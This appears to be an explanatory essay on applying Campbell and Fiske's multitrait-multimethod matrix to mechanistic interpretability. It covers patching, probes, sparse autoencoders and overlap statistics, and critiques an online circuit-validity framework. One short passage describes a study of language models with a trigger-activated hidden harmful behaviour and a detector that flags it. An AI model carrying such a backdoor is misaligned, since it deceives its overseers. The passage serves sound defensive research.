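# Applying the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix to Mechanistic Interpretability Claims

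## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and the claims interpretability makes

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that psychologists use to check whether a test measures what its name suggests. Campbell and Fiske introduced it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). To build one, a researcher measures several traits, such as honesty and courtesy, with each of several methods, such as a questionnaire and ratings from classmates, and then correlates every set of scores with every other. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, has a similar measurement problem. Its researchers report that part of a network does a certain job, or that a pattern of activity represents a certain concept, and each report depends on a particular technique.

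Two techniques may identify the same part of a network as the source of a behavior because it is the source, or because the techniques share a bias. Both might favor parts with large activity, for instance, or rely on the same unrepresentative prompts. The problem is worse with only one technique, because a high score could come from the mechanism or the procedure, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Psychologists developed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to address this problem in questionnaires and ratings.

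### Why one trait or one method is not enough

Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit". A child's score on an honesty questionnaire depends partly on honesty and partly on the child's habits in answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with statements or choosing extreme answers. Those habits would affect a questionnaire about courtesy just as much. Score differences that come from the trait are called trait variance, and those that come from the procedure are called method variance.

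Psychologists had long suspected such effects. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at .63, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and he thought this too high to believe. But his argument rested on common sense, and clever teachers may in fact have good voices. In a study with two traits and one method, either similar traits or the shared method could produce the correlation. A study with one trait and two methods yields a single correlation and nothing to compare it with. The multitrait-multimethod matrix therefore requires several traits and several methods in the same study.

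Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, such as the same test a week apart, and validity as agreement between attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. The difference is one of degree. Agreement between two halves of a test, which have slightly different questions, is a little closer to validity than agreement between two runs of the whole test. A researcher who reruns one interpretability technique with a new random seed and gets the same answer has therefore shown reliability, but almost nothing about validity.

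### Reading the matrix

Campbell and Fiske illustrated the design with invented numbers for three traits (A, B and C) and three methods. The entries for the first two methods are:

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| C1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| A2 | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| B2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
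| C2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

The label A1 stands for trait A under Method 1, and so on. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim presents the same numbers as results from an imaginary study of sixth-grade pupils. Trait A is self-esteem, B is self-disclosure, and C is locus of control, meaning how far people believe that they control what happens to them. Method 1 is a written questionnaire and Method 2 is a teacher's rating.

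The values in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold values are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, which Campbell and Fiske called the validity diagonal. For example, pupils' self-esteem on the questionnaire correlates at .57 with the teacher's rating of it. The triangles just below the reliabilities (.51, .38 and .37 for the questionnaire; .68, .59 and .58 for the teacher) hold correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The six plain values on either side of the bold diagonal are correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and are the baseline for the other values.

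Campbell and Fiske use four criteria to read such a table. The first tests convergent validity, which is whether different methods give similar results for the same trait. The other three test discriminant validity, which is whether a researcher can tell measures of different traits apart.

1. Same-trait, different-method correlations should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify a closer look. Here they are .57, .57 and .46.
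2. Each of these should exceed the baseline values in its own row and column. For self-esteem, .57 has to beat .22, .09, .22 and .11, and it does. The other two traits pass as well. Campbell and Fiske admitted that the requirement sounds too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often fail it.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with the same trait under another method than with other traits under its own method. The questionnaire passes, if narrowly: .57 against .51 and .38 for self-esteem. The teacher's ratings fail. Rated self-esteem correlates at .68 with rated self-disclosure and at only .57 with self-esteem on the questionnaire.
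4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations wherever different traits meet. Self-esteem and self-disclosure are the closest pair in all four triangles, at .51, .68, .22 and .22.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the corollary in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the average correlation among different traits should be about the same under each method. In the invented table, this average is .42 for the questionnaire and .62 for the teacher's ratings, which again suggests a stronger method effect in the teacher's ratings.

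Comparing two cells of the matrix can reveal method variance. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate at .51 when both scores come from the questionnaire, but at .22 when the teacher supplies the self-disclosure score. If the measures are about equally reliable, the gap reflects the shared questionnaire.

How different the two methods are matters as much as how well they agree. In the full table, Campbell and Fiske made the third method (a parent's rating, in Trochim's version) overlap with the second (the teacher's rating). Same-trait correlations between these two methods average .64, compared with .53 between the questionnaire and the teacher's rating. But the baseline, the average correlation between things that ought to differ, rises by more, from .14 to .36, so the higher same-trait correlations alone don't show better validity. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers can probably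 hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement on a trait beyond what the methods share.

### What happened with real tests

Kelley and Krey had published one of the earliest data sets of this form in 1934. They measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren, once through other pupils' judgments and once through a word-association test. The two methods barely agreed, with same-trait correlations of .13, .12, .10 and .16. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78. The highest of these correlations, between honesty and school drive, was almost equal to the reliability of the honesty rating (.80). School drive was the only trait whose cross-method correlation exceeded its baseline. These four traits were the most valid of the eight in the study.

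Noise explains part of this failure, because the word-association scores had reliabilities of only .28 to .42, and scores that unreliable cannot correlate strongly with anything. But noise in the word test does not explain why the peer ratings of different traits correlated strongly with each other. The more likely reason is that pupils' general opinions of their classmates influenced every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect.

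Method effects this large also occur without human raters. In a 1937 study of rats, Anderson measured hunger and thirst with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at .87, about as highly as each correlated with its own retest (.83 and .92). But hunger on the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger in the box.

In the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected, method variance usually exceeded trait variance. Their literature search was not exhaustive, and they acknowledged that their examples included few of psychology's most successful measures. They therefore added a stronger case, in which 124 clinical psychology students were rated on 22 traits by themselves, their teammates and staff. Most of the traits did far better than chance. Even there, students' self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of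 talkativeness (.48) than with teammates' ratings of assertiveness (.46).

Methods may disagree because both are poor or because one of them measures something else. The trait may also not be a single thing, with each method picking up a separate tendency under a common name. Campbell and Fiske thought that this could lead researchers to better concepts instead of making them abandon a test. A successful result is also limited, because a matrix can show only that a trait differs from the other traits in it.

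The boundary between trait and method also depends on the purpose of the study. The habit of agreeing with statements, which contaminates a measure of honesty, is what researchers studying acquiescence want to measure. Marsh and colleagues go further and treat traits and methods as equals, since what researchers label "method" may carry real information.

Campbell and Fiske left readers to judge a matrix for themselves, and critics soon objected. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, record the main complaints. The criteria provide no measure of how far a matrix meets them. They mix random error with method variance, so one unreliable test can make another look contaminated. They also tacitly assume that methods are unrelated to traits and to one another, and that each method affects all traits equally. Cuzzocrea and Sawilowsky (2009), in *Robustness to Non-Independence and Power of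 the I Test for Trend*, examined a test meant to supply the missing number. It takes the lowest, middle and highest value from each region of the matrix and counts how often they break the expected ascending order, from the baseline up to the reliabilities. The test was very strict, giving false positives about 0.2% of the time with random numbers in a two-by-three design, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

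The design is also hard to carry out. Trochim reports that it has had little use because few applied studies can measure every trait by every method. Marsh and colleagues call it widely used but agree that researchers struggle to implement it.

### Heads, circuits and concept directions

Most interpretability research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field and set out the architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long vector of numbers at each token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately.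 Heads and blocks all add their output to the same running total, so the vector h after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer ℓ,

where h_0 is the initial vector for the token. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask what any one component contributed to it.

Some claims are about a single attention head. In small transformers, researchers found heads that help continue repeated sequences, and named them induction heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends from the second B to the C that followed the first B, which makes C the likely next token. Nothing about C itself shows that B came before it, so the induction head depends on a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it.

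The two heads together make up a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them that is supposed to carry out a behavior. A claim about a circuit is stronger than a claim about a head, since it implies that the listed components produce most of the behavior and the others contribute little. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioral variance, but they note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

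Other claims concern concepts. A network's activity at one position is a vector, and many researchers hold that concepts correspond to directions in the space of such vectors. In a much-studied example, researchers average the activity on prompts that a model refuses, subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers, and call the difference the refusal direction. Barez and colleagues caution that even when such a direction works well, it need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

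The traits in the matrix are properties such as "takes part in induction" or "represents refusal", and the methods are the techniques researchers use to detect them.

### What each method outputs and assumes

Activation patching is the most direct test of what a component does. A researcher runs the network on a prompt, then runs it again while replacing the activity of one component, usually with the activity that the component had on an altered version of the prompt. Let M be a measure of performance, such as the gap between the network's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. The result for component S on input x is

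s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced).

The output is therefore one number for each component and input. Patching assumes that the replacement accurately represents the component without the information in question. Some researchers use zeros or average activity as the replacement, and different replacements may give different results. Patching also assumes that the rest of the network does not compensate for the loss. Many behaviors run through redundant pathways, according to Barez and colleagues, so a component with a backup can score near zero even when it contributes to the behavior.

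A separate run for every component or connection is slow, and gradient-based attribution avoids it by estimating the effects. The gradient of M gives the rate at which M would change with a small change in some activity. The version called edge attribution patching multiplies that rate by the actual difference in activity between the normal and the altered prompt:

score ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_normal − h_altered).

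Edge attribution patching scores every connection in the network with two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that M changes linearly over the whole difference in activations between the paired prompts, which may not hold in a network with nonlinear parts. It uses the same pairs of prompts and the same M as patching, so agreement between the two methods is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale. Other attribution methods score the input, such as the words of a prompt, instead of internal connections. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that gradient-based maps of the input can highlight features to which the model is insensitive, and that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same input.

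Weight inspection needs no prompts because the researcher works from the network's learned parameters. A standard attention head computes how strongly position t should draw on position t′ by multiplying a query, W_Q h_t, with a key, W_K h_t′. The product of the two weight matrices therefore shows which pairs of vectors would produce strong attention, regardless of the text. The output is a description of what a component would do, or a score calculated from its matrices. This assumes that suitable vectors reach the component when the network runs, and that the normalization step between layers, which rescales activity, makes no important difference to the result. Weight inspection shares neither prompts nor a performance measure with patching, so agreement between the two should count for more than agreement between patching and its own gradient estimate.

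Probes, by contrast, test what information the activity contains. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. It produces an accuracy figure and the direction along which the two classes separate best. Researchers who use one assume that the property lies along a straight line in the activity and that the training labels are not correlated with something else. Word frequency is correlated with part of speech, for example, so a probe for part of speech may detect frequency instead. High accuracy is also not evidence that the network uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

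Hewitt and Liang proposed a safeguard for probes in 2019 that resembles part of the matrix. Researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property, which keeps the method fixed and replaces the trait with one that does not exist. A 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which the survey also describes, shows why such comparisons matter. They studied models with a hidden harmful behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They built a detector from the difference in average activity between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above .99 where .5 is chance. They attributed this to the two groups of prompts lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. That helps anyone who wants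 a detector, but it makes the high score much weaker evidence that this particular direction represents danger. Directions from unrelated yes-or-no questions would be the natural comparison.

Sparse autoencoders start without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activity h as a few active features from a very large set, and to rebuild h from them. In the standard version, training minimizes

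‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity, z lists the strengths of the features, and λ sets how heavily active features count against the solution. The output is a dictionary of directions, together with the strength of each one on every input. A person or a language model then names a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest, and the naming is a further step that can go wrong. The method assumes that activity really is a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Its results depend on the starting values and on λ. A general feature may fail to respond because a more specific one has absorbed it, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50% of the features never or hardly ever become active.

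Steering changes a network's activity rather than just reading it. The researcher adds a vector v to the activity while the network runs, h̃ = h + αv, and records how the behavior shifts as the strength α grows. A shift is evidence that the direction has a causal influence on the behavior. Linking that influence to the intended concept depends on v altering little else, but an intervention can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behavior through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The vector may be a difference of averages, as with refusal, or the direction of a trained probe. If it comes from a probe, steering tests whether the probe's direction has any effect, but it does not provide a second, independent estimate of the concept's direction.

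Barez and colleagues propose a common protocol for evaluating interpretability findings, and several of its scores correspond to regions of the matrix. Agreement across random seeds is a form of reliability. The correlation between a method's importance scores and the effects of actual interventions is a same-trait, different-method correlation. Specificity, which divides a component's effect on the target behavior by its total effect on a set of behaviors, compares traits under a single method. Under the protocol, researchers calculate these scores separately and do not measure each of several behaviors with each of several methods. Campbell and Fiske found a similar problem in psychology in 1959. Full matrices were rare, and most studies reported either an isolated same-trait correlation or a set of same-method ones, which tended to hide how much of the scores came from the method.

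## How a claim about a circuit is entered in the matrix

The website Mechanistic Validity contains a detailed proposal for applying the matrix to circuits. Its framework, whose formal specification dates from May 2026, is for judging claims that some component carries out some computation in a particular model. The framework sorts existing techniques, such as patching and weight inspection, by the kind of evidence each produces, and introduces no new ones. It grades claims on a scale from "proposed" to "validated". According to the site's *The Five Validity Types*, no published paper has reached the top grade.

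The site is anonymous and names no institution, although it refers to results from "this project". It appears to have drawn no published response, and its proposals are supported only by its own arguments. Other researchers were calling for stricter standards at about the same time. *Position* (2026) audits ten papers and calls on interpretability researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for claims that a circuit is as small as possible.

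### Circuits as traits, techniques as methods

In the framework, each trait is a circuit and each method is a technique for finding circuits. With k circuits and m methods, there are km sets of results, and comparing every set with every other gives a km × km table.

Most of the site's examples come from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers (*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2*, 2025). The examples involve three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to "17" and should complete the year with a number above 32. In subject-verb agreement, it should choose the verb form that fits the subject. In 2022, Wang and colleagues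 traced indirect object identification to 26 of the 144 heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To enter this claim in a matrix, a researcher needs at least one more circuit, such as the one for greater-than, and at least two methods, such as patching and weight inspection. That gives four sets of scores and six correlations between them.

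The trait also needs a definition that doesn't depend on either method. If "the indirect-object circuit" means whatever patching returns, then weight inspection that returns other heads has measured something else, and the two methods cannot disagree. *Mechanistic Validity* rejects this reading and treats circuits as real structures that techniques detect with some error, so a disagreement between techniques is a finding that needs an explanation. The matrix requires some such view, because trait variance makes sense only if the trait exists apart from its measurements.

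Each method must then produce a score for each circuit, and this can be harder than it sounds. For heads that copy tokens, the site's weight-based score is

CopyScore(h) = the average over tokens t of M_t,t / max_j M_t,j, where M = W_U W_OV W_E.

Here W_E turns a token into a vector, W_OV is the head's effect on a vector it attends to, and W_U turns the result into scores for possible next tokens. A head scores 1 if, for every token tested, it promotes that token at least as much as any other. Under the framework, a copying head should score above 0.5, and a score below 0.3 rules out the label "name-mover". But the framework uses the same score for induction heads, which also copy, and the two tests may differ only in their lists of tokens. If a researcher entered name-moving and induction as two traits, the two columns of weight-based scores could be almost identical, and the different-trait,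 same-method correlation would be close to 1 by construction. Greater-than is a better task to pair with the indirect-object task, because its heads have a separate weight-based test, which checks whether they promote later years over earlier ones.

### When two techniques count as two methods

Campbell and Fiske wanted methods that were as different as possible. Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families* turns this into a classification of evidence into six families. Causal evidence comes from intervening on the network, and structural evidence comes from its weights alone. Representational evidence concerns the information in the network's activity, and behavioral evidence compares a circuit's outputs with the full model's. Information-theoretic evidence measures in bits how much a component's activity reveals about a variable. Measurement-theoretic evidence concerns how reliable the other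 measurements are.

Agreement between method families is stronger evidence because the families fail in different ways. Patching can miss a head's contribution when backup heads compensate for it, but this does not affect weight inspection, which never runs the network. Weight inspection may find structure that the network never uses on real text, an error that patching can reveal.

The two techniques must therefore come from different families and share no major assumption. Patching and a weight classifier qualify, as do edge attribution patching and a linear probe. Replacing a head's activity with zeros and replacing it with an average do not qualify, because both intervene on the same activity and share the same weaknesses. A pair also fails to qualify if one technique starts from the other's output.

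The Mechanistic Validity site does not follow its own rule in *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*, which lists six instruments in a table and accepts any two from different rows. Activation patching and edge attribution patching have separate rows, though both are causal and one approximates the other. Bootstrap stability, which means repeating an analysis on resampled prompts, also has its own row. Patching plus a bootstrap of the patching results would therefore pass as two methods, though it is one method and a check on its reliability.

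Even the recommended pair may be less independent than it looks. Mechanistic Validity's *B09 — Weight Classifier* describes a classifier that predicts from a head's weights whether the head belongs to a circuit. The site selects the classifier's heads using F1, an accuracy score that requires a reference list of correct answers. If that list came from patching, the classifier has been trained to reproduce patching's results, and some of the agreement between the two methods comes from that training. Mechanistic Validity warns against using a reference circuit from the same family as the technique under test. The warning should apply equally to a classifier's training labels.

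### Heads, prompts or models as cases

A correlation also needs cases, which are the rows in a table of scores. In psychology the cases are usually people. For neural networks they could be components, inputs or whole models, and the choice determines what a high correlation means.

If components are the cases, GPT-2 Small provides 144 rows, one for each head. Each row contains the head's patching effect and weight-based score for the indirect-object task, and the same two scores for the greater-than task. The correlations show whether the techniques pick out the same parts of this network. Most of the framework's examples take this form, and Mechanistic Validity's *F06 — Inter-Rater Reliability* similarly uses the connections between components as cases. Using components is the natural choice for a claim that consists of a list of heads, but it covers only one trained network. The heads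 in a network are also not independent of one another, so 144 heads may carry much less information than 144 people.

When inputs are the cases, the researcher chooses one head or circuit and gives each prompt a row. One column holds the score that patching already yields for each prompt. A second could hold the output of a probe, or the head's attention to the repeated name. The correlation between the columns would show whether the techniques agree about when the mechanism is active, which a list of heads cannot show. This is often the obvious arrangement for claims about concepts, since a refusal probe and a sparse autoencoder feature both give a value for every prompt. However, it excludes weight inspection, because the weights are the same for every prompt and a column of identical numbers cannot correlate with another column.

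With models as cases, each row is a separate network, perhaps one of several copies trained from different random seeds. Each column records how strongly the networks show a circuit according to one technique. Researchers can then check whether networks that show the circuit more strongly by one technique also show it more strongly by another. This is closest to the original design, with networks in place of people. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) already uses models as cases for benchmark scores, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does so for questionnaires.

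Circuits are harder to compare across models. The fifth head in the ninth layer of one network has no specific counterpart in a network trained with a different seed, so the researcher must score the circuit as a whole. The circuit itself may also differ between networks. *FlyHack* (2026) reports that the circuits meeting its criterion varied among trained versions of flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows that of the real animal.

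The choice matters because two techniques could pick the same heads in every one of 25 networks and still rank the networks in opposite orders by the strength of the circuit. A high correlation over heads supports a claim about where the circuit is in one network, but not about how its strength compares across networks.

### How much overlap is a lot

Many circuit-finding techniques end with a list of components. To compare two lists, Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* uses the Jaccard similarity:

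J(C_A, C_B) = |C_A ∩ C_B| / |C_A ∪ C_B|.

Agreement between two methods is the number of components that both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. A value of 0.5 or higher passes. Agreement above 0.6 is called "strong", and agreement below 0.3 means that the circuit depends on the method.

These cut-offs vary across the site. Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* uses "strong" for values of 0.7 and above, while Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* uses it for values of 0.5 and above. In the criterion for convergent validity, the recommended 0.5 pass mark applies to circuits of up to 20 components, which excludes the 26-head indirect-object circuit. The site gives no derivation for any of these numbers, so they are best read as rules of thumb.

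Their main worked example has a patching circuit of 26 heads and a weight-based circuit of 24 heads, with 20 heads in common. The two lists contain 30 different heads between them, so J = 20/30 = 0.67, which is strong by one of the site's scales and moderate by another. To see how much of this could be luck, it helps to sort all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small:

| | In the weight-based circuit | Not in it | Total |
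|---|---|---|---|
| In the patching circuit | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Not in it | 4 | 114 | 118 |
| Total | 24 | 120 | 144 |

If the weight-based method's 24 heads were chosen at random, an average of 26 × 24 / 144 ≈ 4.3 of them would also be in the patching circuit, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09. An overlap of 20 heads would therefore be far more than expected by chance.

The Jaccard similarity makes no allowance for chance, but the phi correlation does. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a head is in the circuit:

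φ = (20 × 114 − 6 × 4) / √(26 × 118 × 24 × 120) ≈ 0.76.

Phi is 0 when the overlap is exactly what chance predicts and negative when it is smaller. Because it is a correlation, it can go straight into a matrix. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* recommends a similar measure, Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement p_o with the rate p_e that chance would produce:

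κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the example, the methods agree on 134 of the 144 heads, or 93%. They would agree on 71% by chance alone, because most heads are in neither circuit. Kappa is therefore also about 0.76.

The correction matters most when a matrix contains both large and small circuits, because raw Jaccard values in different cells are then not comparable. Two methods that each picked half of the heads at random would share about 36 of them, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, which counts as "moderate" in the formal specification. Two random circuits of 12 heads would share one head on average, for a similarity of about 0.04.

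Selection rules can also lower the similarity. In the site's guide to convergence checks, edge attribution patching nominates the top fifth of components, which would be about 29 heads in GPT-2 Small whatever the task. If a weight classifier nominates 12 heads, all among those 29, the similarity is only 12/29 = 0.41. This is below the pass mark, although the methods differ only in how many heads they include. The difference in size also limits phi, to at most 0.60. The guide suggests comparing circuits at matched sizes and over a range of thresholds, which would show how much the result depends on the cut-off.

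Another option is to correlate the scores of all 144 heads instead of comparing lists, as the site does with Spearman's rank correlation. This avoids the cut-off, but most of the ranks then belong to heads that contribute little to any one task, and the order of those heads may be largely noise.

None of these corrections removes a bias that both methods share. Phi and kappa measure how far two methods agree beyond random selection, but methods don't select at random. Both might favor heads with large weights, for example. This would raise the overlap between their versions of the indirect-object circuit, but also between one method's indirect-object circuit and the other's greater-than circuit. A matrix includes this second overlap only if it covers several circuits.

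### Where the site's own overlaps come from

The 0.67 in the worked example is useful for showing the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that the methods agree, because it comes from supposing that a weight classifier finds 20 of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and 4 others. The formal specification lists the same figure as a "project estimate", with the verdict "strong convergent validity". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* estimates about 0.61 for the same comparison and adds that nobody has reported a systematic comparison between activation-based and weight-based versions of the circuit. It also contains the framework's only matrix for actual circuits, which covers the indirect-object and greater-than tasks with patching and weight analysis. Of its six distinct cells, one holds the 0.61 estimate and the other five hold question marks.

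The similarity also depends on what counts as the circuit. By the site's count, about 20 of the 26 heads form the core, and 6 are backups that take over when researchers disable the main name-movers. A researcher might reasonably leave the backups out, since the model doesn't need them in normal operation. Leaving them out would raise the similarity to 20/24, or 0.83, if they were the six heads that the classifier missed. It would lower the similarity to 14/30, or 0.47, if the classifier had found all the backups and missed six core heads. The definition could therefore decide whether the claim passes.

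For subject-verb agreement, the site reports a similarity near zero between a weight-based circuit and one from edge attribution patching, and labels the figure as observed. It describes this as one of its most informative findings and offers three explanations. The weight classifier may choose heads that look suitable but do nothing, or edge attribution may miss heads with small gradients. Both methods may also be correct about different properties, with the classifier identifying heads that could do the task and edge attribution identifying heads that actually do it.

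Mechanistic Validity's *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* proposes an experiment to decide between these explanations. Researchers would patch the heads from the weight-based circuit and measure interchange intervention accuracy for both sets of heads. This is how often swapping part of the activity between two prompts changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. If the classifier is wrong, its heads should do no better than random directions. If edge attribution is wrong, patching the classifier's heads should have a large effect. If both are right about different things, the classifier's heads should score well on interchange interventions but show little effect under patching.

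The experiment is still a plan, and the report of the disagreement is a template with blanks for the component lists, the circuit sizes and the exact similarity. Without the sizes, readers can't tell whether the overlap is lower than expected by chance, which is about 0.04 for two 12-head circuits. Nobody outside the project can check the result, though it may well be real.

The convergence guide then applies the same near-zero result to the indirect-object circuit and grades that claim "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible circuits. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.67. If the weight-based circuit shared 20 of patching's 26 heads and none of edge attribution's, edge attribution could share at most 6 heads with patching, the technique it is meant to approximate.

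### Two comparisons that the framework runs together

Even a carefully measured overlap fills only one cell, and it needs others for comparison. The framework states the requirement as

r(ia, ib) > r(ia, jb) for every j ≠ i,

where i and j are circuits and a and b are methods. On the left is the agreement between two methods about one circuit. On the right is the correlation between circuit i by method a and circuit j by method b, which share neither circuit nor method. This is Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, that agreement should exceed the baseline.

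The accompanying sentence describes something else. It requires two methods to agree more about one circuit than a single method's results for different circuits agree with each other. In symbols, that is

r(ia, ib) > r(ia, ja),

which is Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. It is usually harder to meet, because results from the same method share that method's biases. A researcher who followed the formula could approve a matrix that the sentence would reject.

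The site's account of measurement validity gives a fuller condition, r(ia, ib) > r(ia, ja) > r(ia, jb), which includes the comparison within one method. Its second inequality also requires different circuits to correlate more strongly under the same method than under different methods, which Campbell and Fiske did not require. Methods with no method variance would fail this requirement because the two correlations would be equal. The second inequality describes how method effects usually look, and a matrix should not have to satisfy it.

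The framework has another test of whether a circuit is specific to its task, the selectivity ratio. Let F(C, T) be the faithfulness of circuit C on task T, meaning how well the circuit reproduces the full model's performance there. Then

S(C) = [F(C, T_found) − F(C, T_other)] / F(C, T_found),

where T_found is the task on which researchers found the circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit has no faithfulness on the other task, 0 means that it does equally well on both, and a negative value means that it does better on the other task. The formal specification counts any positive value as a pass and anything above 0.5 as strong. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* instead divides the score on the target task by the score on a control task and suggests a ratio of at least 2. That is the same as S ≥ 0.5, so a circuit with S = 0.2 would pass the specification's test and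 fail the criterion's.

The two versions also differ on the other task, which should be related to the first in the specification and unrelated in the criterion. A related task is more informative, because an indirect-object circuit will probably do badly at arithmetic in any case, whereas subject-verb agreement also requires a model to keep track of grammatical roles. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes similar negative controls, which check whether an intervention on a circuit damages other behavior and whether it beats simple alternatives.

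According to the site, no published circuit paper reports a selectivity ratio. The ratio would be worth having, but it cannot fill a cell of the matrix. It takes the heads that one method found for one task and tries them on another task, while the matrix compares the heads that a method finds for each task separately. Mechanistic Validity's *F04 — Discriminant Validity* comes closer with

D = 1 − r_disc / r_conv,

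where r_disc is the correlation between one method's scores for two tasks, and r_conv is the correlation between two methods' scores for one task. D is positive when r_disc is smaller than r_conv, and the authors regard values above 0.5 as good.

### Three invented matrices

Nobody has filled in the framework's matrix for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, so matrix A below uses invented numbers to show how to read one. The cases are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, and each entry is a correlation between two columns of scores.

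| Matrix A (invented) | Patching, indirect object | Weights, indirect object | Patching, greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, indirect object | **.75** | | |
| Patching, greater-than | .30 | .15 | |
| Weights, greater-than | .15 | .30 | **.75** |

The bold values show how well patching and weight inspection agree about the same circuit. The two values of .30 compare different circuits under one method, and the two values of .15 compare different circuits under different methods. Matrices B and C have the same layout, with equal values for each kind of cell:

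| Invented matrix | Same trait, different method | Different trait, same method | Different trait, different method | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .75 | .30 | .15 | .60 |
| B | .75 | .80 | .65 | −.07 |
| C | .40 | .70 | .20 | −.75 |

A, B, and C all satisfy the framework's formula, because .75 exceeds .15, .75 exceeds .65, and .40 exceeds .20. Only A also satisfies the sentence that accompanies the formula. In B and C, one method's scores for two different circuits are more alike than two methods' scores for the same circuit.

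Matrix A meets Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. Results from patching and weight inspection correlate strongly for the same circuit and much less for different circuits. The .30 is twice the baseline, which suggests a modest method effect, but one too small to explain the .75.

Matrix B has the same agreement between methods as matrix A, so reporting only that number would not distinguish the two. Matrix B meets the first two criteria but narrowly fails the third, .75 against .80, and a new set of prompts might reverse that result. The baseline of .65 matters more, because it shows that patching scores for the indirect-object task predict weight-based scores for greater-than almost as well as they predict those for their own task. The two tasks may use many of the same heads, in which case the claim to have found two separate circuits is wrong. Or both methods may favor heads with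 some general property, such as large weights or a position late in the network. Two circuits are too few to decide between these explanations. A third circuit that plausibly has little in common with the others would help, because a general bias toward certain heads should raise its correlations too.

Matrix C passes the second criterion and arguably the first. A correlation of .40 over 144 heads would be clearly different from zero if the heads were independent cases, though it counts as weak on the framework's scale for rank correlations. The matrix fails the third criterion by a wide margin. Two sets of scores correlate at .40 when they share a circuit and at .70 when they share a method, so the method appears to matter more than the circuit. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because very noisy scores would not normally correlate at .70 with anything.

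Reliabilities would strengthen that argument, and a real matrix should include them. For patching, a researcher can score every head on each half of the prompts and correlate the two sets of scores. If the reliability is too low, more prompts should help. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that multiplying the number of prompts by n changes a reliability of r to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), so doubling the prompts would raise .60 to .75. Weight inspection has no prompts to split, and repeating the same calculation on the same weights gives a perfect score that shows only that the calculation is repeatable. A researcher using a weight classifier could instead train it several times on different samples of labeled heads and compare its choices.

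None of the three matrices can test Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, that the traits should show the same pattern of relations under every combination of methods. Two circuits form only one pair, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding subject-verb agreement as a third circuit would give three pairs, and a researcher could then check whether the same two circuits are most alike under both patching and weight inspection.

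## Matrices already computed for AI explanations, benchmarks and questionnaires

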